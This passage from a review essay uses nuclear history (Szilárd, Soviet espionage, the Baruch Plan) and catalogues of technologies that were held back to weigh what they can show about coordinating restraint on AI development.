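A single case can be enough to show that a bold idea can get a hearing from national leaders, regardless of how writers found the case. The physicist Niels Bohr, for example, put international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and the American government later made it official policy. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose study of the Baruch Plan is one of Hatz's 43 works, make a broader suggestion that radical proposals become possible when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. Both conditions were present in 1945, but so were many others, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge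 the limits of a single case. To test their suggestion, researchers would need to find other disruptive technologies that arrived in a time of crisis, including any that prompted no radical proposals.

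## Histories of early attempts to control the atomic bomb

Three of the works that Hatz reviews each study a single episode in enough depth to examine its causes. Katja Grace's study, whose findings appear in MIRI's *New report* (2015), is about Leó Szilárd's attempt to stop physicists from publishing on fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) follows the wartime race to build the weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) examines the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. All three are careful histories written with AI in mind. Where their conclusions fall short, it is mostly because each work covers only one case.

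### Szilárd's campaign for secrecy

Szilárd has a reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology years in advance and reducing the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, had Grace study him because of that reputation. MIRI had picked the case for its outcome, but it wanted her to check whether the outcome was real. AI Impacts, a research project, lists Szilárd's efforts among past attempts to head off a predicted danger. It asks how well each attempt fits that description before asking whether it succeeded, so the list can include failures.

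Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron striking one atom released two more neutrons, those could strike other atoms, and the reaction would multiply. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British military to hold the patent in secret. Grace could not tell whether he wanted the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither.

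For five years Szilárd could easily keep the idea of a chain reaction secret, because hardly anybody else had thought of it. Ord names only one other person who had, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. Then, in January 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Within about a week, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realized that a chain reaction might be possible, before Szilárd, who had a bad cold, had warned any of them.

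Szilárd's colleagues resisted for different reasons. In a memoir printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilárd recalls that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Niels Bohr believed that science had to be open, but he cooperated with the attempted voluntary ban, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account published in 1945.

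Leading American and British physicists agreed to the ban, but Joliot-Curie refused. Smyth thought he refused because a letter had gone to an American journal before all the Americans had joined. Ord suspects that Joliot-Curie, like Fermi, wanted to publish his own hard-won discoveries. In April 1939 his team reported that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and by the end of the month German officials had held a secret meeting on the subject. Grace concludes that this publication led several powers to start nuclear programmes.

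Szilárd did better in the United States. He persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement of graphite, and the physicist Louis Turner not to publish the idea of a plutonium bomb. The American authorities later blocked such papers systematically, partly because of his lobbying.

If Szilárd's push for secrecy slowed Germany down, it most likely did so by keeping Fermi's measurement of graphite unpublished. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons, and very pure graphite works well. German physicists measured it, got the wrong answer and gave up on it, which left them dependent on heavy water, a scarce substance that came mainly from one plant in Norway. Fermi's figure would have exposed the mistake. However, Soviet physicists published the correct result in an American journal in 1940, and according to Ord nobody who needed it seems to have noticed. A paper by Fermi, who had just won a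 Nobel Prize, might have drawn more attention, but the Soviet publication is rough evidence that releasing his figure would have made little difference.

The secrecy about plutonium, however, may well have delayed the Soviet Union rather than Germany, the country Szilárd feared. German physicists worked out the plutonium idea for themselves in July 1940, without Turner's article, while the Soviets didn't know about it until spies told them in 1943. Overall, Grace judges that Szilárd probably slowed the German project on average, across the ways events might have gone, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. She therefore calls his success limited or ambiguous.

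Grace also checked the best-known part of the story, the 1939 letter in which Szilárd and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt. The letter did come before the bomb, but the committee that Roosevelt set up achieved little for three years, and its head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. The United States then spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three. Ord credits the change to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied to the report, so a history that stopped at the letter would credit the wrong people.

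### Soviet spies and the Manhattan Project

By 1943 secrecy no longer depended on persuading colleagues, because the US Army ran the Manhattan Project and hid its main laboratory at Los Alamos, in the New Mexico desert. Soviet intelligence still obtained atomic secrets. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had already passed on a summary of the British report finding that a bomb was feasible, which had been completed two months earlier. In March 1943 Moscow learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, supplied a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb. One Soviet estimate put the total material obtained at 10,000 typed pages. Ord reports that estimates of the time this saved the Soviets usually run from one to two years.

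Ord uses this to argue against building more powerful AI first and sorting out safety just before it reaches general intelligence, as some people have suggested. That plan needs a lead over rivals long enough to stop and do the safety work. Ord argues that even if a developer's security were as good as that of Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, and the developer would lose the time set aside for safety. He concludes that safety research has to go on alongside the work of making AI more powerful.

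The range of two months to two years is not very reliable. By Ord's dates, American physicists realised in May 1940 that plutonium should work in a bomb, and the Soviets found out almost three years later. (The delay is about two years if counted from early 1941, when chemists first isolated plutonium.) The range also leaves out secrets that never leaked, since they have no delay to measure. The spies seem to have missed at least one important problem, the "poisoning" that can slow or stop a running reactor. The Soviets learned how much it mattered by comparing two editions of an official American report and noticing that the later one omitted a sentence.

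The gap between having the ideas and having the bomb was bigger. Even with everything Fuchs and the others sent, the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until 1949, four years after the Americans. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, did not test one until 1952. Money and industry explain much of the delay, since a country that had the plans still had to find uranium and build factories. Scientific work made up only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, by Ord's reckoning, while about two thirds went on building plants.

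Whether a lead in AI would survive a theft depends on what is stolen. Rivals who steal a training method still need the chips to use it, so the lead may last, but rivals who steal the trained model have the finished product. Hatz cites Girish Sastry and colleagues, who argue that the spread of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. A lead in AI could therefore vanish faster than the lead in the bomb did, but we can't learn whether it would from the Manhattan Project.

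Ord himself raises the main objection, which is that only the Soviets spied this well, and they had unusual help, including existing networks and sympathisers who refused money. He guesses that spying will still be effective, but his advice doesn't depend on that guess being exactly right. A plan that leaves safety until last fails if the secrets leak once, and the Manhattan Project alone shows that they can leak under tight wartime security.

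### From the Acheson–Lilienthal Report to deadlock

While the spies were at work, a few officials and scientists were asking what would happen when other countries had the bomb. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, needed a policy to present to the commission, so he set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Oppenheimer led its technical advisers.

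Their report of March 1946 held that inspection alone would not be enough. It proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could help to make a bomb, and would supply governments with fuel for power stations. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no country would gain much advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The advisers hoped to "denature" the fuel by mixing in material that would make it useless for weapons. Other scientists criticized this idea at once, and it never worked.

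President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he made the plan tougher and friendlier to business. He announced it on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a plan that reversed the order of the steps.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
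|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | UN authority owns them all | UN authority runs the dangerous ones, private firms mine and refine | Stay with governments |
| First steps | Gradual exchange of information | Survey of Soviet resources | Ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up in the last stage | Given up in the last stage | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | Early warning, with plants balanced among countries | Swift punishment that no country can veto | Each country's own laws, and the veto stays |

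Neither side accepted the other's plan. At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, which in practice ended it, although talks dragged on.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from this history, and the most persuasive concern how governments behaved. Secrecy made officials worse at their jobs. In January 1946 American planners prepared for war on the assumption that they had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, told people that the Soviets were about twenty years from a bomb. He was counting on a secret American effort to corner the world's uranium, so few people could argue with him. Hard-headed officials gave international control important support,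 but they withdrew that support as soon as talks stalled.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw a more speculative lesson, that advocates of idealistic policies should look for allies among officials near the end of their careers. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, came to support international control shortly before he retired, and Byrnes may have acted partly because he was losing influence. The evidence is weak because it consists of two men, each with several possible motives.

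### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Writers have drawn different lessons from the Baruch Plan's failure. Boudreaux and colleagues, in the RAND study that Hatz reviews, blame terms that favoured the United States. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Guerreschi, who runs the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, hopes to succeed with a better way of negotiating treaties. A June 2026 LessWrong post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, tells the story but expresses uncertainty about which lessons matter most. That uncertainty seems justified, because the plan failed only once and any of its features can look like the cause.

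To choose among the explanations, we have to ask what each one predicts about the records. There are three main candidates.

| Explanation | What the records should contain if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal terms | Soviet officials privately weighing the terms, and giving ground when the terms improve | No interest in better terms |
| American secrecy and domestic politics | American choices that spoiled an offer Moscow might have taken | A Soviet refusal that does not depend on those choices |
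| A Soviet decision to build the bomb whatever was offered | A programme that starts before the offer and never slows, and private papers that treat the talks as publicity | A pause in the programme, or serious work on a deal |

Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, after Hiroshima. Byrnes set up his committee in January 1946, and Baruch presented his terms that June. So neither Baruch's terms nor the politics behind his appointment can explain why the Soviet Union started racing for the bomb, though they might explain why it continued.

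The Soviet programme continued throughout the talks, as the idea of a fixed decision requires. This is a hoop test, but an easy one, because a government willing to accept fair terms would probably also keep building until it got them, as the Americans did. Suppose the chance of an uninterrupted programme was 95% if Stalin would have refused every deal, and 90% if he would have accepted a fair one. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the evidence raises the probability of a fixed decision from 50% to 51%.

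Stalin's papers are more useful. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, goes through them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any checking. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking on this point, and proposed adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved two days later, commenting only that inspectors for ordinary arms and for atomic energy should be separate.

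This looks like a real concession, and it corrects older accounts such as the one from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, which describes six months in which neither side showed any inclination to change its stated position. But the new inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had its veto. The cables are about answering criticism, and nobody in them discusses what it would take for Stalin to give up the bomb. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, which required a sensible-looking alternative whether or not he wanted a deal.

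This evidence is not conclusive, since no document orders Soviet diplomats to refuse every possible offer. The nearest thing to proof is a remark Gromyko made forty years later. He was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. If he was right, the Soviet refusal was partly a judgement about the Americans. On Zaidi and Dafoe's account that judgement was correct, because by mid-1946 the US government had lost hope in international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

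The argument that the plan's terms were unequal is strong but incomplete. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviets' only bargaining advantage was what the Americans didn't know about their research and uranium, and that the plan asked them to disclose both before the Americans gave up anything. The Soviets had good reason to fear disclosing this information. Some American generals wanted to attack before the Soviets had a bomb, and American planners were struggling to find targets that a survey of Soviet resources might have revealed.

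The Soviet grievance was genuine, but Stalin might have refused even without it. Nobody offered him equal terms, so we can't know. Even the milder Acheson–Lilienthal Report would have let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage, while the Gromyko Plan would have required it to disarm almost at once. There may have been no order of steps that both sides could accept. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans without seeming to the Soviets to threaten their survival.

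American politics explains much of the offer. Truman picked Baruch to please Congress, and Baruch then insisted on abolishing the veto. Critics such as Acheson thought this hardly mattered, since a serious violation would wreck the agreement with or without a veto. But politics can explain the failure only if a better offer would have tempted Moscow, and as we have just seen, there is little evidence that it would have. Wartime secrecy is harder to dismiss as a cause, because it came before Stalin's crash programme. By early 1945 spies had probably told him that his allies were buying up the world's uranium. Bohr had wanted to bring the Soviets in before anyone used the bomb. Ord thinks there was little to lose by trying, but doesn't claim to know whether it would have prevented the arms race.

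So the explanation that fits the evidence best is that the Soviet Union had decided to build the bomb, and Stalin would not have given it up on any terms the Americans were likely to offer. The documents don't show that he would have refused every possible offer. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that enough causes were at work for it to happen even without some of them. They think only a very different history could have saved international control, such as one in which Stalin died in the autumn of 1945 or the two powers had equal military strength.

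This weakens the lesson that Boudreaux and colleagues take from the case, without refuting it. The Soviet complaints support their claim that rivals will see a plan to lock in one country's lead as unfair, but don't show that a fair plan would have worked. Boudreaux and colleagues seem to accept this, since they doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what stability would mean and see a benefit in holding back.

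The surviving records may also bias accounts of why international control failed. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they know far more about Washington than about Moscow. In an interview with the Nuclear Museum, Holloway recalls relying on official statements, opaque military writing and whatever the US government released, until access to sources improved in the late 1980s. Such sources give a detailed picture of Baruch's vanity and Groves's scheming but little of Stalin's reasoning, which makes it easy to blame the failure on the people whose letters we can read.

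### What a single case can settle

Even with these gaps, the three histories are enough to disprove some general claims. Many people in 1946 believed that another major war would wipe out cities and kill millions, but the great powers still failed to agree on international control, so fear of catastrophe is not enough by itself to produce it. Fermi's decision to hold back his graphite result shows that ambitious scientists do not always publish, and Fuchs's spying shows that strict wartime security does not always work.

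The American offer also shows that a radical scheme can become official policy, however cynical some of its backers were. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) use the history in roughly this way. They treat an international monopoly on advanced AI as one of three options worth considering and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible.

We can't use the histories to estimate rates, such as how often secrets leak. Ord describes the bomb as something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one. That helps with technical questions, such as how easily a good team could make a mistake about graphite. It helps less with questions about control, because the five programmes shared the same physics and the same war, and only the Soviet Union put serious effort into spying on the others.

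Zaidi and Dafoe face the same limit. They suggest learning from the many decisions within the episode and putting less weight on how it ended, which is sound advice for studying how officials think. But they chose the atomic bomb partly because so many powerful people had taken it seriously and debated international control, so they can't use it to estimate how often a dangerous technology gets that kind of attention. They name aviation as the next best comparison, and Zaidi has written separately about proposals made between 1920 and 1945 to put it under international control.

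## Lists of technologies that were held back

The history of one weapon doesn't show how often people hold back from a dangerous technology. Some writers think they almost never do. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote in *The Coming Wave* that for technologies as broadly useful as AI, "proliferation is the default". Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, quotes a longer-term claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Several researchers have replied with lists of technologies that people had reason to build or spread but didn't.

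A single sound example of a technology that was held back refutes the claim that people always build whatever is powerful and feasible, but no list of examples can refute Bostrom's version, because a technology that nobody has built so far may still arrive. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote many of the case studies below, concedes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that most of the evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. A pause of that length may be enough for somebody who wants a few decades to make AI safe.

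### Three catalogues

Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar who catalogued analogies for AI, has the longest list, with about 160 candidate cases. He includes any case of delay, restraint or abandonment, whether one actor chose it, several agreed on it or outsiders imposed it. He rates each case for how strong the restraint was and how well it transfers to AI. He calls these ratings subjective and warns that many entries need much more work.

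*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a sample of technologies that were held back. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early project similar to the internet. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. The criteria for inclusion are broad enough to admit the shuttle, even though nobody had decided against it.

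AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a much stricter rule, collecting cases in which an actor could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then study the promising ones. They have studied three and listed eleven more as plausible.

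Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, set out to answer Suleyman. He looked for technologies that resembled AI in who was driving them and why people objected, and that had faced protests which might have mattered. (He has joined AI protests himself and says so.)

| Catalogue | Entry rule | Time per case | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maas | Any delay, restraint or abandonment | Not stated | Restraint is more common than people assume |
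| AI Impacts | An actor forgoes large gains because of harm to others | Not stated | Social norms backed by regulation can outweigh large gains |
| Harrison | Similar to AI, with protests that may have mattered | Two to four hours (two to five in his summary) | Protests made restraint more likely in all six case studies |

The first case in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) is geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. The paper puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it. According to Heninger, this is because governments won't act without outdoor experiments, which climate scientists and environmental groups have opposed. Two teams have planned such experiments since 2010, but neither went ahead.

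The second case is nuclear power. AI Impacts' nuclear power study compares France, which gets 70% of its electricity from reactors, with three countries that turned away from them. Italy closed its four plants after a referendum in 1987, and Germany decided to phase out its own after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The United States kept its reactors but tightened its safety rules so much that new ones became unaffordable. Reactors begun there in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s.

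The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. He blames the incentives of ethics boards, which are criticized for approving a harmful trial but rarely for blocking a useful one. Heninger's claim that regulators reduced these trials almost to nothing is too strong, since about 30 begin each year, or 2% of infectious disease trials, according to PharmaVoice.

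Harrison's cases are geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, ozone-destroying CFCs, and genetically modified crops. For each, he estimates how much protests mattered by subtracting the probability of the outcome without protests from its probability with them. He estimates a difference of 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's freeze on new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and 1 to 15 points for Sweden's decision to give up its nuclear weapons programme.

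Harrison's estimates are limited by the few hours of reading behind them. He writes that Italy never introduced nuclear power, but it had run four plants. He is more careful about the two geoengineering experiments. A Harvard committee suspended a test flight in Sweden for the first, SCoPEx, about a month after environmental groups and the Indigenous Saami Council publicly demanded that it stop. Harrison gives protest 30 to 60 points in that case. He gives it only 10 to 30 for SPICE, a British project, because the lead scientist blamed its halt on a conflict of interest over a patent.

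### Successes without a denominator

All three catalogues select technologies because they were held back and don't count the dangerous ones that weren't, so we can't use them to work out how often restraint happens. Even if Maas added another 160 entries, we still wouldn't know whether people hold back from one dangerous technology in two or one in a hundred. Heninger says that governments don't ban most technologies or stifle them with rules. He thinks they often do ban the frightening ones, and that these bans "sometimes work".

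The two stricter catalogues also select cases by the cause of the restraint. AI Impacts includes a case only if concern about harm to others explains the restraint, so its cases can't show how often such concern succeeds. Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, but Harrison left it out, partly because technical trouble and rising costs may have mattered more than protest. Leaving it out makes sense for studying how successful protests worked, but a campaigner deciding whether to protest also needs to know about protests that failed. AI Impacts' nuclear study includes an example from France, which kept building reactors despite significant anti-nuclear protests.

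Suleyman's sample is no better, because he reasons mainly from general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press, which by definition spread through the whole economy. A technology that somebody stopped early could not be in the sample, and that alone is enough to make proliferation look inevitable. Harrison objects on different grounds, arguing that lone tinkerers developed many of these technologies, while large companies and rival states drive AI.

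Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, lists failures alongside successes. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely to please the dairy industry. Governments have spent decades trying to suppress recreational drugs, which remain widespread. Sandberg also doubts some of the commonly cited successes. Suleyman counts the Ottoman Empire's long resistance to printing as a temporary victory over technology, but Sandberg finds little evidence that the Ottomans ever banned it comprehensively. His list is the best of the four for seeing what distinguishes bans that work, but it omits technologies that nobody tried to control.

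### Restraint that leaves few records

Maas argues that the usual bias runs the other way. People remember weapons that appeared and treaties that collapsed, but rarely remember weapons that nobody built. His list contains only publicly documented cases, and governments may have considered and dropped many more technologies without leaving usable records. Other technologies are so completely absent today that nobody thinks to ask whether they were ever a real option.

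Maas argues that hindsight hides more cases. When a government drops a promising weapon because of its risks or cost, later observers tend to conclude that the weapon could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. They then count the case as good engineering judgement rather than restraint. Maas accepts that this reading is sometimes right. Some projects ended because people thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of political infighting. In a few, though, he finds genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public opinion. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than national self-interest would predict, and better than people at the time often expected.

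He is right that some cases of restraint may be missing from the record, but technologies that nobody restrained may be missing too. In the invented example of 40 dangerous technologies, 10 were restrained, a rate of 25%. If historians found 10 more that governments had quietly dropped, the rate would rise to 40% (20 of 50). If they instead found 30 harmful technologies that had spread without anybody proposing to control them, it would fall to 14% (10 of 70). With both discoveries it would be 25% again (20 of 80). Nobody knows how large either group is, so we can't correct the record just by deciding to be more optimistic.

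### Countries that considered the bomb

For one entry on Maas's list, nuclear weapons, other researchers have also counted the cases where restraint failed. Maas writes that countries undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a programme and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. One summary of the paper puts the number that launched a programme at 16, while Bleek's publisher puts it at 17.

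Nine of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons still have them. South Africa, the tenth, built six warheads and dismantled them. The share of countries that ended up without nuclear weapons depends heavily on how far a country must have gone toward building them to be counted.

| Starting group | Countries | Armed today | Share without the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members of the United Nations | 193 | 9 | 95% |
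| Undertook or considered a programme (Maas's upper figure) | 38 | 9 | 76% |
| At least explored one (Bleek) | 31 | 9 | 71% |
| Launched one (Bleek, higher count) | 17 | 9 | 47% |
| Launched one (Bleek, lower count) | 16 | 9 | 44% |
| Built or inherited weapons | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Built weapons | 10 | 9 | 10% |

The first row is nearly useless because most countries never had both the means and a reason to build a bomb. Maas's claim of a "majority" is true of countries that explored the idea but not of those that launched a programme. The row for inherited weapons adds Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Including them triples the share that disarmed, although none of the three had built its own arsenal.

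South Africa could also count as restraint if the question is which countries have the bomb now, or as a failure of restraint if the question is whether a country that starts a programme will succeed. Counting it as a failure lowers the 47% to 41%. The count also depends on how a nuclear power is defined. Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear* names eight countries that had tested a weapon by 2006, and adds South Africa and Israel separately.

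The launched programmes are probably the better comparison for AI, since companies and governments are well past exploring whether to build it. But the programmes that stopped at the exploring stage may include the most successful cases of restraint, and excluding them because they never got far would repeat the mistake Maas warns about.

A forecast made at the time partly avoids this problem because it sets the list of cases before anyone knows the outcome. An article excerpted by the history site Bunk recounts that after India's nuclear test in 1974, the CIA judged that ten other countries had the potential and the incentives to follow. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa did. Even if all three were among the CIA's ten, the other seven did not. This supports Maas's point that contemporaries expected worse, unless the CIA was exaggerating the danger.

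We can't tell from any of these rates why countries stopped, or whether they had a free choice. A country still working on a bomb would also count as one without a bomb. AICGS's *The U.S. and German Approach to Non-Proliferation* counts at least nineteen states that cut back their nuclear ambitions or abilities, and describes the cutbacks as "partly voluntary, partly forced". Sweden was able to build a bomb by the late 1950s and formally gave up in 1968. According to Harrison, it did so because the weapons would have offered little protection and might have drawn it into a war, the money was needed for the welfare state, and the issue threatened to split the governing party.

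### Restraint or lack of interest

Early electric cars are one of the weakest entries in Maas's sample. He writes that they held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then lost it because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and dreamed of touring. But touring requires a car that can travel far and refuel easily, and early batteries made both difficult. The masculine image of petrol cars may also have come partly from their longer range and the hand crank needed to start them.

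Delivery companies could help separate the two explanations, because they had little reason to care how manly their vans looked. If they gave up electric vehicles as quickly as private motorists did, cost or range is the more likely cause. Either way, this was hardly restraint, because buyers preferred a rival product and nobody was trying to hold electric cars back.

Weather warfare is a better candidate, but Maas seems to credit the wrong cause. He writes that treaties ended the American weather control programmes of the Vietnam era. By Harrison's account, the best known of them, Operation Popeye, ran from 1967 to 1972 and stopped two days after a journalist exposed it. The treaty against military weather modification came five years later, in 1977, so it can't have ended Popeye, though it may have helped to prevent another such operation. Sandberg adds that cloud seeding was limited and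 unreliable, so armies may have lost little by giving it up. He also attributes the success of bans on human reproductive cloning to very low demand.

To show that a case involved restraint, a historian needs evidence that somebody with the power to go ahead wanted the technology and thought it would work. The best evidence, such as budgets, prototypes and feasibility studies, dates from before the decision, because people reinterpret their motives afterwards. Germany's nuclear phase-out passes this test. The plants were running, and in 2010 the government extended their lives, which was expected to earn the owners about €73 billion in extra profit. The government reversed the extension the next year. Several energy companies then sued, with Vattenfall seeking €4.7 billion, which is strong evidence that they had not lost interest in nuclear power.

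Another useful test is whether work on a technology increases once the obstacle is gone. Before 2006, scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering. Then Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, broke the taboo with a paper of his own, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. That is good evidence that the taboo, rather than a lack of interest, had been holding the research back.

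It is less clear that anything has held back geoengineering itself. The trillions of dollars in benefits would be spread across the world, and Heninger puts the net gain to a single large country at around $10 billion a year. An oil company would gain little, and a coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less. Korzekwa says the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation is this uncertainty about who could capture the value. He also isn't surprised that nobody has used geoengineering yet, because the damage from warming is still fairly small and the technique works within months or years.

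Interest in geoengineering is now growing. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the start-up wants governments as customers. The sum it raised is a hundred times what Harrison reported for an earlier start-up in the field. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, finds that states and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, points out that the world still hasn't decided whether to use it. If somebody does, geoengineering will become a case of delay rather than restraint.

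Cost is the most common alternative explanation, but restraint can itself make a technology expensive. Heninger estimates that moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear power would save $16 billion a year, or $20 on each of 800 million megawatt-hours. The estimate assumes that nuclear power would be much cheaper under different rules, and the saving nearly vanishes when nuclear power is compared with natural gas. Even if American utilities just made a sensible business decision, the technology alone doesn't explain the price, because South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost.

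Heninger doesn't know whether opponents of nuclear power meant to price it out of the market or regulators did so by accident. To find out, someone would have to study the motives of the officials who wrote the rules. Demand for nuclear power has picked up again. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes technology companies making deals with reactor start-ups and with developers that finance and build new plants.

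### Evidence from remote societies

Some of Maas's cases come from places very unlike the modern world, such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who banned firearms for 250 years. A critic could reject them all as irrelevant to AI. Maas (2026), in *No True Scotland*, defends using premodern and remote societies as evidence about how technology develops. He worries that people who believe in a single path of progress dismiss every exception by deciding that the society wasn't a proper technological civilisation, so that no evidence could ever count against their view.

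He rejects each of the usual tests for a proper civilisation. Requiring great monuments favours societies that built in stone. In the second century the Kushan people built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down. Requiring good treatment of the population would exclude many inventive but brutal empires. Requiring a society to outlast its rivals introduces survivorship bias, because it leaves out the losers' inventions.

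The most serious objection is that an ancient society's freedom to go its own way may tell us little about companies competing today. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner argued that capitalism pushes technology in a predictable direction, whereas technical change before capitalism was more a matter of chance. Maas replies that agrarian societies were changing too, and that historians can't agree whether coal, population, printing or culture caused the industrial revolution. Without an agreed cause, they have no principled way to decide which earlier societies were on the path to it. Slower change might also make the effects of one invention easier to isolate. Maas concedes that we can learn more from recent societies similar to our own.

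Maas argues persuasively that we shouldn't throw such cases out in advance. But admitting them all doesn't fix the sampling problem if the people who collect them look for surprises. Maas also wants ordinary cases included. Heilbroner's objection still applies when somebody draws a lesson for AI. The shoguns could keep guns out partly because they governed the whole country and had closed it to most outsiders. Suleyman notes that Japan eventually had to adopt foreign technology. Harrison answers that even a short pause could be vital for AI, and Japan's isolation lasted almost 300 years. But no government today has the kind of control over everyone who could build AI that the shoguns had over Japan.

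### Features that made restraint easier

Maas himself doubts that the record transfers well to AI. He finds that when a single country or organisation held back, the technology often took many steps to build, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable to sell along the way. Often one institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. He judges these features absent or weaker in AI, which makes restraint less likely. AI also lacks many of the features that helped countries agree on joint weapons bans.

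These features come from cases of restraint, so they need checking against technologies that went ahead. The atomic bomb had most of them. It took years of work with an uncertain result, had nothing to sell in the meantime and belonged to the US Army, which built it anyway. The features aren't necessary for restraint either, since Germany gave up a profitable industry with several owners. They may still make restraint more likely. Sandberg, who did look at failures, similarly concludes that bans tend to work when the equipment is large and visible, few people want the technology and one authority decides. He finds that they tend to fail when the technology is cheap to copy, strongly desired and held by many parties.

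AI is a mixed case by those standards. Heninger points out that training the most advanced models takes expensive hardware, and only a few companies can supply some of the parts. But demand is very strong, and anyone can copy a finished model. Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of geoengineering or nuclear power. He adds that a nuclear reactor under construction is easy to spot, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

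Sandberg also asks how much restraint would be enough. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants produces roughly half the waste, so partial restraint is worth having. But if a single powerful AI system could cause a global disaster, a ban would have to stop every developer, and he found no completely effective ban in his survey.

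## Comparisons of research moratoria in the life sciences

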